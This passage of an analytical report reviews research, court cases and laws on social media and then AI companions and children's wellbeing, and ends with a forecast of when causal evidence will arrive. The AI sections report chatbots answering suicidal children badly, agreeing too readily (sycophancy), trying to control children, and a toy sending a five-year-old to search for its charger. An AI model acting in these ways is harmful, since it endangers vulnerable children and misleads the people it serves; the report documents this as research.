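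Murthy asked whether anyone had shown social media to be safe, while the committee asked whether anyone had shown that it harms teenagers in general. When the evidence is weak, the answer to both questions is no. A drug company has to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a social media company doesn't have to do the same for its app. Whether it should have to is a political question that more research can't answer.

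In June 2024 Murthy went further, asking Congress in a New York Times essay to require warning labels on social media like those on cigarettes. He argued that doctors have to act without perfect information in an emergency. The evidence on teenagers had hardly changed since his advisory. According to After Babel, both warnings relied heavily on the higher risks among heavy users, which are only associations. Minnesota and California passed warning label laws in 2025.

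### What the companies' own researchers found

By then the public knew that Meta had been studying the question too. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied before leaving. In slides from 2019 and 2020 about surveys of teenagers, Meta's researchers had written that teenagers blamed Instagram for increases in anxiety and depression. One in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body-image problems worse, and one in five said it made them better.

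Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems. It said that girls who struggled with any of the other 11 issues in the survey more often reported that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both the slides and the reply rely on teenagers' own explanations of their feelings, and a girl can't know how she would have felt without Instagram.

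Surveys are better evidence of direct harms, because a 14-year-old who receives an unwanted sexual message on Instagram knows where it came from. In a 2021 survey led by Arturo Béjar, then a consultant to Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, and 10.8% reported bullying. The results became public in 2023. Haidt and Rausch estimate in After Babel that about 5.7 million adolescents receive such advances each week, apparently in the United States alone. That looks like a mistake, because only about 13 million Americans are aged 13 to 15, and even 13% of all of them would be about 1.7 million.

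In 2020 Meta also ran an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to After Babel, they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. Meta did not publish the result. One of its researchers warned that keeping it secret would look like the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Outsiders learned of the study about five years later, in November 2025, when a court unsealed filings in a lawsuit by American school districts. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, added that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they stopped using it.

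Participants' expectations are a problem in such experiments, as in the academic trials, but they are a reason to publish a result with a warning or to run a better study. Meta took part in a better study that same year, a large trial with outside academics whose results came out in 2025. Outside researchers had reported in 2019 that adults who left Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better, so Mercury would have added little to scientific knowledge and mattered more as evidence of what Meta knew.

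Lawyers have obtained internal messages from social media companies. In one chat, a Meta researcher called Instagram a drug and said "We're basically pushers". A senior data scientist wrote that some users were clearly addicted, and an internal TikTok group linked compulsive use to anxiety and poorer memory. Lawyers picked these lines from a huge number of documents, and an employee's opinion can't establish what causes depression. But a jury deciding whether a company was negligent has to consider what its staff believed.

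### The verdicts of March 2026

Two American juries reached verdicts within two days of each other. On 24 March 2026, in a case brought under New Mexico's consumer protection law, a jury found that Meta knew it was harming children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties.

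The next day a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Jurors had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had been negligent and whether their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, even if it was not the only cause. They also had to decide whether the companies knew, or should have known, that their platforms could be dangerous to minors, and whether they had adequately warned of the danger.

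The court told jurors to ignore what KGM had seen in posts and videos, because American law protects companies from liability for content other people post. Her lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said its records showed she had averaged about one minute a day on its short videos.

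After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and that two consistently disagreed with the other ten. The jury awarded KGM $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and the rest from YouTube. It recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the trial judge refused a new trial in early June and that both companies appealed in July.

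KGM's case was a test case for thousands of others, but the next cases ended without verdicts. Two more teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial, involving two other teenagers, ended during jury selection in early November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

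In August, Meta reached its largest settlement, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). It also agreed to limit under-18s to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram by default (Kovac, *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, 2026). Even very large settlements are poor evidence about harm, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because thousands of trials would cost more than the settlement.

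The New Mexico case continued without a jury before Judge Bryan Biedscheid. In August he ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. He also ordered Meta to add warnings, hide "like" counts for minors and limit them to 90 hours a month.

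The limit of ninety hours a month is three hours a day, about what 13-year-olds in Bradford already spend on social media, so it would mainly affect heavy users. The judge left autoplay, endless feeds and recommendation algorithms alone because Meta's competitors use them too. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed and said these features had played a very important role in problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said it was unclear which features do the most harm, and that the evidence on each would be weaker than the evidence on all of them together. The order set no deadline for the changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

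### One plaintiff and a whole population

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. California requires stronger, "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages. Scientists usually want several teams to find results that chance and confounding can't easily explain. They can leave a question open for decades, while jurors are expected to answer it within days.

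The two standards can lead to different conclusions even when everyone accepts the same figures. In the earlier example of 10,000 teenagers, heavy use caused at most 67 of the 160 cases of depression among heavy users, or 42%. Suppose all 160 sued, with no other evidence. Each claim would probably be false, so a jury should reject them all, even though heavy use may have caused the depression of up to 67 plaintiffs.

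At the relative risk of 2.65 that Kelly's team found for girls, heavy use would cause 62% of cases. Because that is more than half, every plaintiff should win, including the 38% who would have been depressed anyway. The share passes half when the relative risk passes 2. This assumes that heavy use causes the whole association, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

Jurors also hear evidence about the plaintiff herself, such as her medical records and her own account of her childhood. They can decide that a girl with a difficult home life would have been unhappy anyway, but that Instagram made her considerably unhappier. Studies of average effects cannot confirm or refute that conclusion about one person.

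A product can also harm some people badly without visibly changing the average. Suppose social media lowered the mood of one teenager in 100 by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore compatible with the National Academies' conclusion. In After Babel, Haidt and Rausch similarly distinguish between whether a product is safe and whether it has harmed a whole population. They believe social media is unsafe and has very likely harmed the population, but accept that their evidence doesn't prove any particular plaintiff's case.

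Judge Biedscheid's ruling is harder to reconcile with the National Academies' findings, because it concerns a whole state's young people. He had seen internal documents that the committee lacked, and he needed to find only that Meta had contributed to the crisis, without determining how much. Still, his ruling is one judge's reading of disputed research, and a higher court may overturn it.

### Australia's age limit

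Legislators don't have to meet either standard of proof. In late 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and applies to ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. They must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids* (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the law doesn't stop a 14-year-old from watching YouTube without an account.

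Barnes and colleagues published one of the first evaluations of the law in the BMJ in June 2026. They surveyed 436 adolescents just before it took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% of those users had a fake account, and some used another person's.

| Age at the second survey | Used social media every day | Used a restricted platform every day | Used a restricted platform in the past week |
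|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% before, 49% after | 60% before, 52% after | 95% before, 86% after |
| 14–15 | 78% before, 69% after | 77% before, 65% after | 98% before, 89% after |
| 16 and over | 80% before, 89% after | 89% before, 85% after | 100% before, 96% after |

To estimate the law's effect, the team compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over, who should be alike in most other ways. Only 87 participants were close enough to the cut-off for the test of daily use. The estimated difference was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points lower to 83 points higher. That interval is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction, and the researchers acknowledge that the study was too small.

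The simple percentages are more informative. Daily social media use fell by nine points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by nine among older teenagers, which suggests that the law may have had some effect. But for daily use of the restricted platforms, the two groups' changes differed by eight points rather than 18, so the effect was probably modest.

Later, larger surveys show a similar pattern. Stanford University's Social Media Lab is evaluating the law for eSafety, Australia's internet regulator, in a study of more than 4,000 children aged 10 to 15 and one parent of each. The first results, published in July, showed that more than eight in ten teenagers were still on social media after three months and that most of the children used it as often as before. Parents had become less aware of what their children did on it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). eSafety blamed the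 companies for failing to introduce effective age checks.

The newest study, published in JAMA Pediatrics on 7 December 2026, surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July, seven months after the country's under-16 social media ban took effect. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created one. At least 26 must therefore have lost one account and had another. Daily use among the 136 was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million accounts, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026), but a count of closed accounts doesn't show how many children stopped using social media.

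Some people feared that teenagers would replace social media with AI companions. In the BMJ study, 23–40% of participants, depending on age, said they spent less time with AI companions after the law began, and 8–12% said they spent more. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the eSafety evaluation found no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots. Most teenagers had kept their social media, so they had little reason to replace it.

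Other countries began to follow Australia before these results were available. Indonesia and Brazil soon passed their own restrictions. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 to ban accounts for under-15s, and Britain announced its ban for under-16s in June. Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were also moving towards similar laws, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Twelve American states have passed restrictions, but federal courts have blocked most of them on free-speech grounds, as the Supreme Court did with California's ban on selling violent games to minors.

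### Why the law has not yet tested mental health

If Australian teenagers' mental health stays the same, that won't show that social media was harmless if most of them kept using it despite the law. Suppose the law made one in ten under-16s give up social media, and each of them gained 0.17 standard deviations, the average benefit that Burnell's team found in trials. The average gain across all under-16s would be 0.017 standard deviations, and a study would need about 54,000 teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

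Weak compliance also removes the law's main advantage over the trials. Supporters hoped that teenagers would leave social media together and meet in person again. With more than four in five still using it, a girl who loses her account is in much the same position as one who quits alone for a trial. Any improvement would also be hard to attribute to the law, because if use hardly changed, something else was probably the cause.

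Compliance may improve. Barnes and colleagues note that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30–50% after age checks became compulsory, and Australia's government is investigating whether the platforms have obeyed the law. Barnes and colleagues planned a second follow-up for December 2026, and the Stanford researchers will follow up with the families in their study one and two years after the law began. Barnes and colleagues think the law may help children who have not yet started using social media the most, and that its full effects may not be clear for a decade. Children who were eight when it took effect will not turn 16 until 2033.

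| Date | Social media and mental health |
|---|---|
| Wide adoption | 2006 among American teenagers who were online; 2013–14 for smartphones |
| First public alarm | 2011 at the latest |
| First study | 2006–07 at the latest for teenagers' use |
| First credible causal evidence | 2019–22 that Facebook slightly lowers young and older adults' wellbeing; none yet for under-18s |
| Acceptance | 2023 by the US Surgeon General, as a risk that nobody had ruled out; not by the National Academies in 2023; 2024 by Australia's parliament; 2026 by two American juries and a New Mexico judge, with appeals pending or planned |

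## AI companions: adoption and evidence so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2026, 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used it or a similar chatbot, according to *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children by Common Sense Media, an American research and advocacy group. Children who use AI mostly want entertainment or help with schoolwork. Fewer treat a chatbot as a companion, but their number is hard to estimate because children also confide in chatbots sold as assistants.

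### How the question changes the answer

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), also for Common Sense Media, is the source of the best-known figure. It reported that 72% of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. The survey described AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", such as Character.AI and Replika. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion also counted, but homework helpers did not.

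Some teenagers probably still counted ordinary chatbot use as companion use. When asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program". Robb wondered about this too, because the total was so high (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). Only 33% of the teenagers reported a social use, such as practising conversation (18%), emotional support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) or romance (8%).

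In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) at the Australian regulator eSafety asked about particular apps instead. In February and March 2026 they showed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 a list of apps, then sorted the apps by how companies marketed them. Of these children, 78% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but only 8% had used a companion such as Character.AI. Even among 13- to 17-year-olds, the share who had used a companion was 10%, one-seventh of the American figure. The two countries may differ somewhat, but the different wording of the questions probably explains most of a gap that large.

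Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant, or about 39% of all the children, had used it for something personal or social. This category is very broad. It includes advice about physical health, so a girl who asked ChatGPT about a sprained ankle is counted along with one who told it she had no friends. Among assistant users, 28% (about 22% of all the children) had used one socially, for instance to chat about their interests, role-play or flirt, and 20% (about 16% of all the children) had talked to one about their feelings or problems.

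Only 45% of the children who had used an app sold as a companion reported any personal or social use of it. Some may have been reluctant to admit such use, because the researchers recruited the children through their parents, and fewer than half of the parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked a narrower question. Its *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI and that 11% have used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". If the 11% refers only to children who use AI, it is about 6% of all children. In the 2026 American survey, 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. Most of them did so rarely, and about 11% of all the children did so at least once a week.

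Adoption estimates also depend on who is surveyed. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents through a website for paid online studies. In these families, 58% of the children and 52% of the parents had used a companion app, compared with 8% and 5% in Australia. Herbert's team also recruited the Australian families from an online panel, but used quotas to match the national population.

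| Survey | Children | What counted | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Any AI companion, including ChatGPT used as one | 72% |
| Robb and Mann, 2025 | US, 13–17 | A social use, such as friendship or role-play | 33% |
| Herbert and colleagues, 2026 | Australia, 10–17 | An app sold as a companion | 8% |
| Herbert and colleagues, 2026 | Australia, 10–17 | An assistant used for any personal or social reason | About 39% |
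| Ofcom, 2026 | UK, 8–17 | AI used as someone to talk to or as a friend | 11% or about 6% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | AI used to discuss feelings or personal problems | About 32% |

Probably between 5% and 40% of children have tried using a chatbot of any kind as a companion. Only the broadest survey question gives a figure above 50%.

Toys with built-in chatbots are harder still to count, and neither the Australian survey nor the 2026 American one listed them. Research on how children play with them has barely begun. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three such toys during two sessions in October 2025. The children treated the toys as social beings and tried to work out what kind of character each one was. When a toy misunderstood them or gave an odd answer, they tested and provoked it.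 Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a toy that ran low on battery and told a five-year-old boy to find its charger. He began searching the house, and the toy never suggested asking an adult.

### Deaths, lawsuits and unsafe products

Public alarm about AI companions has mostly concerned acute harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a suicidal child, rather than slow changes in how children make friends or handle quarrels.

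In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, who had talked about suicide with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. A 2026 lawsuit, reported by Education Week, blamed a school-issued Chromebook for the mental health crisis of a 13-year-old who had used it to ask Google's Gemini about her mental health.

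Some accounts describe slower changes. Robb and Mann mention a 17-year-old who became isolated and had violent outbursts after using AI companions. A parent may well notice such a change, but adolescents also withdraw and lose their tempers for many other reasons.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle the Setzer case and several others. Like Meta's settlements, neither decision is good evidence of what caused the harm.

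Chat logs make these cases more informative than most complaints about television or games. A log can show that a chatbot answered a suicidal child badly, which is a defect whether or not the answer affected what the child did next. But researchers can't tell from the log what the child would have done without the chatbot, since a teenager may turn to one because they already want to die and are looking for someone to tell.

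Individual cases also can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in a country die by suicide in a year and half of all teenagers regularly use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 500 of those who died would have been regular users, and some would have told a chatbot about their despair. If chatbots instead caused 20 deaths and prevented 30, parents might sue over the 20, but nobody would know which 30 teenagers were alive because of a chatbot.

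Regulators can find unsafe products without first establishing whether AI companions harm children. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and published its findings in 2026. None of the four had robust age checks, relying instead on app store ratings or on users giving their own age. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a message. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and neither checked all its AI models for unlawful or harmful material.

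The notices seem to have had some effect. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s there. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai restricted chat to paying subscribers, and Nomi promised further age checks. Dangol and colleagues cite similar concerns about toys. In independent tests of AI toys on sale, safeguards sometimes weakened as a conversation went on.

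Surveys give a rough idea of how often children encounter such problems. In Australia, 20% of children who had used an AI assistant or companion reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common was a chatbot trying to control them in some way (13%), while 6% said a chatbot had given them harmful advice. In the 2026 American survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of them told a trusted adult. These figures include both mild and serious experiences and don't show how many children were harmed.

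### What surveys and trials have found about wellbeing

Children who often use AI are lonelier on average. In the 2026 American survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs 8.5. Age could explain part of the difference, because 16- and 17-year-olds are nearly twice as likely as 9- to 12-year-olds to use AI every day and may be lonelier for other reasons. The survey also counted every kind of AI, including search summaries and homework help.

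What people use AI for seems to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of young adults in which using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning was associated with less. As with social media, causation could run in either direction.

Nagata's team also describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, apparently because distressed teenagers used it to escape their feelings and find connection. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. This is evidence that distress leads to dependence rather than the reverse, and Odgers proposed the same direction of causation for social media. But it is a single study, and it measured dependence on AI in general rather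 than on companions specifically. Nagata and colleagues still think distress and heavy use may reinforce each other, and they note that most of the research is cross-sectional.

The longest study of companion app users followed adults. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, aged 18 to 90 with an average age of 30, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively participants used the chatbot, whether they used it for companionship, and how much they told it about themselves.

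None of these measures at the start had a significant direct link to wellbeing a year later, after the team adjusted for initial wellbeing and later use. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of use. The team also found small indirect links of −0.02 to −0.03. People who used the chatbot more at the start tended to use it more a year later, when heavier users had slightly lower wellbeing.

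The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The team measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the same link would appear if people became unhappy during the year and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly 63% of the original participants also dropped out. At the start, those who returned had been less happy and had used the chatbot less intensively than those who dropped out. The team adjusted for such differences, but only for those it had measured.

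Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

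These assigned differences had little consistent effect. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But the time they spent was not randomly assigned, so this result is a correlation, and lonely people may have had more time to fill. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It is therefore good evidence that a different voice or topic makes no large difference to adults within a month, but it provides little evidence about the effect of having a chatbot at all. A ten-year-old who starts confiding in a chatbot may also react quite differently from an adult who already has friends and a job.

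### How companions might affect children's relationships

The simplest proposed mechanism is that time with a chatbot displaces time with friends. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who were more engaged with Character.AI at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak, with coefficients of about 0.15 in magnitude. The team asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so it couldn't tell whether that time had fallen. The results would fit equally well if people used the chatbot more because they already spent little time with others, for example after moving to a new city.

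Robb and Mann found that 80% of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time with friends than with the companions, while only 6% spent more time with the companions. However, 33% of users had at some point discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. If AI companions displace time with people, the loss of these conversations may matter more than the total hours. In the 2026 American survey, only 5% of children said they would talk to a chatbot first about their feelings, but the share was 16% among those who rated their happiness at six or lower.

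A second concern is that chatbots agree too readily. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that support them. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with an overly agreeable AI made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. A boy who has quarrelled with his best friend might get sympathy from a chatbot when he needs to hear the friend's side, and over several years he might get less practice at apologising. That lasting effect is plausible, but a study of a single conversation can't test it, and some friends and parents also take a child's side.

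Children may also become attached to a chatbot that seems to care about them. Kim and colleagues tested how much this depends on the chatbot's style. They had 11- to 15-year-olds read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose group had ignored their ideas. One chatbot made warm statements such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". The other was also supportive but reminded the student that AI has no feelings.

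| Children's average rating, from 1 to 5 | Warm chatbot | Chatbot that stressed it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

About two-thirds of the children preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the other, and the rest liked both equally. Parents also preferred the warm one, but less strongly. Kim and colleagues concluded that children found the two about equally helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky, since the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. Removing the warmth might also make a chatbot's advice seem less useful.

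Children who preferred the warm chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the other, and their family relationships were weaker by about half a standard deviation. These differences are uncertain because only about 35 children preferred the other chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that wording changes a child's first impression of a chatbot. But the children only read two short conversations between a chatbot and someone else, so the experiment can't show whether they would have become attached or been hurt by an attachment.

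Misplaced trust could affect younger children in particular. In 2025 Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden gave 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds 21 questions and let them put each one to either ChatGPT, which answered aloud, or a parent in a nearby room. Seven questions were about facts, seven about the children's own lives and seven about other people's behaviour, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The averages below are converted from the scores in *Mum or the Machine* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

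| Type of question | Six-year-olds: questions to ChatGPT, out of seven | Eight-year-olds: questions to ChatGPT, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people's behaviour | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Children asked a chatbot about other people as readily as they asked it how far away the moon is, even though it doesn't know the classmate they are asking about, as a parent might. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's answers about people could influence the language in which children learn to think about others.

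The children mostly chose to ask a parent when the question was about their own lives, and 82% said the AI could make mistakes, so they were not simply gullible. Each child had also chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes before the test, and the novelty may have made it more attractive than a parent. The study took place in one Swedish university city, and nobody asked the children why they chose as they did. Choosing whom to ask also doesn't show whether a child believes the answer or acts on it.

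Teenagers are more sceptical of companions. In Robb and Mann's survey, 23% trusted companions' advice quite a bit or completely, and half trusted it little or not at all. Trust was higher at 13 and 14 (27%) than at 15 to 17 (20%). Children may grow out of misplaced trust, or the younger group may stay more trusting because they encountered chatbots at an earlier age.

### Possible benefits

Some of the same features could help a child. A chatbot is available at night, and a shy teenager can practise a difficult conversation with it without embarrassment. Internet Matters (2025), a British online safety organisation, reports that 12% of children who use AI chatbots talk to them because they have no one else to speak to, so for these children a chatbot may not be taking the place of a friend.

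Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 studies, policy documents and other sources. They found the strongest support for therapeutic chatbots, which guide users through structured mental health exercises. These reduced symptoms in the short term in some settings. Evidence that general companions reduce loneliness over the long term was still emerging. Good results for therapeutic chatbots can't be applied to Character.AI, where a user may talk to a fictional character for hours with no treatment plan.

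Most evidence that AI companions benefit children comes from children's own accounts. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users said they had used a social skill in real life after practising it with a companion, most often starting a conversation. They may have learned the skill elsewhere, or might have learned it anyway. Among the American children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support, but the survey doesn't show how many then got it.

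The children who might benefit most from AI companions may also be the most vulnerable. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app, compared with 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. Among teenagers, 27% of those who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse had used one, compared with 8% of those who were straight, although the first group included only 96 teenagers. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some teenagers in this group lack people like themselves in their offline lives. If vulnerable children are more likely to use companions, a simple comparison of users with non-users could make companions look harmful even if they helped.

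### Which of the five dates have passed

People worried about talking machines for children before ChatGPT was released. In 2015 the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, which had earlier fought Disney over baby videos, opposed Mattel's talking doll Hello Barbie, partly because it recorded children's conversations. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the companion chatbot Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to minors.

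Legislators and regulators have also acted, mainly against acute harm. A California law from October 2025 requires companion services to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. Since March 2026, Australian rules have required companion chatbots to provide crisis information and either block sexually explicit material or check users' ages. Neither depends on proof that companions change how children develop. The break reminders come closest to addressing a slower harm, but legislators adopted them as a precaution.

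| Date | AI companions |
|---|---|
| Wide adoption | 2025 among American teenagers by the broadest question; not yet by narrower ones |
| First public alarm | 2015 for talking toys; 2023 at the latest for companion chatbots |
| First study | 2025 at the latest |
| First credible causal evidence | None yet on children's wellbeing or development |
| Acceptance | 2025 in Californian law and 2026 in Australian rules, mainly for acute risks; none yet for a developmental effect |

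## How the delays compare and what caused them

The table below compares the dates for each case. Figures in brackets are years after wide adoption, or before it if negative. An asterisk marks a date that people dispute or that would change under another reasonable definition. Many of the alarm and adoption dates are the latest possible, so some of the intervals could be longer.

| Case | Wide adoption | First public alarm | First study | First credible causal evidence | Acceptance |
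|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1930–31 | 1935 (4 to 5) | 1941 (10 to 11) | None | No clear date |
| Television and aggression | 1953–54 | 1952 (−1 to −2) | 1958 (4 to 5) | Short-term: 1960s* (about 10). Lasting: none | 1972* (18 to 19) |
| Baby videos and early screen use | 2006 | 1999 (−7) | 2007 (1) | Teaching words: 2009–10 (3 to 4). Lasting harm: none | 1999* (−7) |
| Violent games | 1999 | 1976 (−23) | Mid-1980s (about −14) | Short-term, adults: 2018–19* (19 to 20). Lasting, children: none | 2005* (6) |
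| Compulsive play | 1999 | 1981 (−18) | 1998 (−1) | None | 2019* (20) |
| Social media | 2006* | 2011 (5) | 2006–07 (0 to 1) | Adults: 2019–22* (13 to 16). Under-18s: none | 2023* (17) |
| AI companions | 2025* | 2023 (−2) | 2025 (0) | None | 2025*, for acute risks (0) |

In five of the seven cases, people raised the alarm before half of children or households had the technology. For radio and social media, the alarm came within about five years. Causal tests took much longer and addressed easier questions than the ones parents were asking. They covered adults, children's behaviour over minutes or days, or whether babies had learned a short list of words. Nobody has yet produced credible causal evidence on whether any of the seven technologies has a lasting effect on children.

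Official acceptance has not reliably followed the evidence. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised against television for babies ten years before the first trials of baby videos. The American Psychological Association took its position on violent games 13 years before larger and better experiments found little or no effect. One reason may be that institutions read different studies. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

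Individual experts disagree just as much. When Britain was about to announce its ban for under-16s, Rafe Clayton of the University of Leeds told the Science Media Centre that the global evidence supported such restrictions. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues had written in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that numerous recent reviews clearly did not support drastic action. Courts don't always give a date either, because a company can settle mid-trial, as Meta did with a teenager in October 2026, according to Claims Journal.

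### A forecast for AI companions

Researchers found some credible causal evidence in four of the earlier cases, roughly 3.5, 10, 14.5 and 19.5 years after wide adoption. If AI companions reached wide adoption in 2025 and the delay is in the same range, the first such evidence would arrive between 2028 and 2045, with a midpoint around 2037. It would probably concern adults or short-term effects.

This calculation leaves out radio and compulsive play, which still lack causal evidence. If we count their delays as longer than the other four, the middle of the range moves to about 2042. If we instead count from the first alarm, causal evidence took about 8 to 11 years each for television, baby videos and social media, which would mean 2031 to 2034 for AI companions. For violent games, it took more than 40 years.

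Estimates for lasting effects on children have even less evidence behind them. The closest precedent is the study of preschool television and school test scores, which was published in final form in 2008, about 54 years after television's wide adoption. With the same delay, a comparable result for AI companions would appear around 2080. But the pupils in that study sat their tests in 1965. If someone had analysed the results promptly, the delay would have been about 12 years, which corresponds to 2037 for AI companions.

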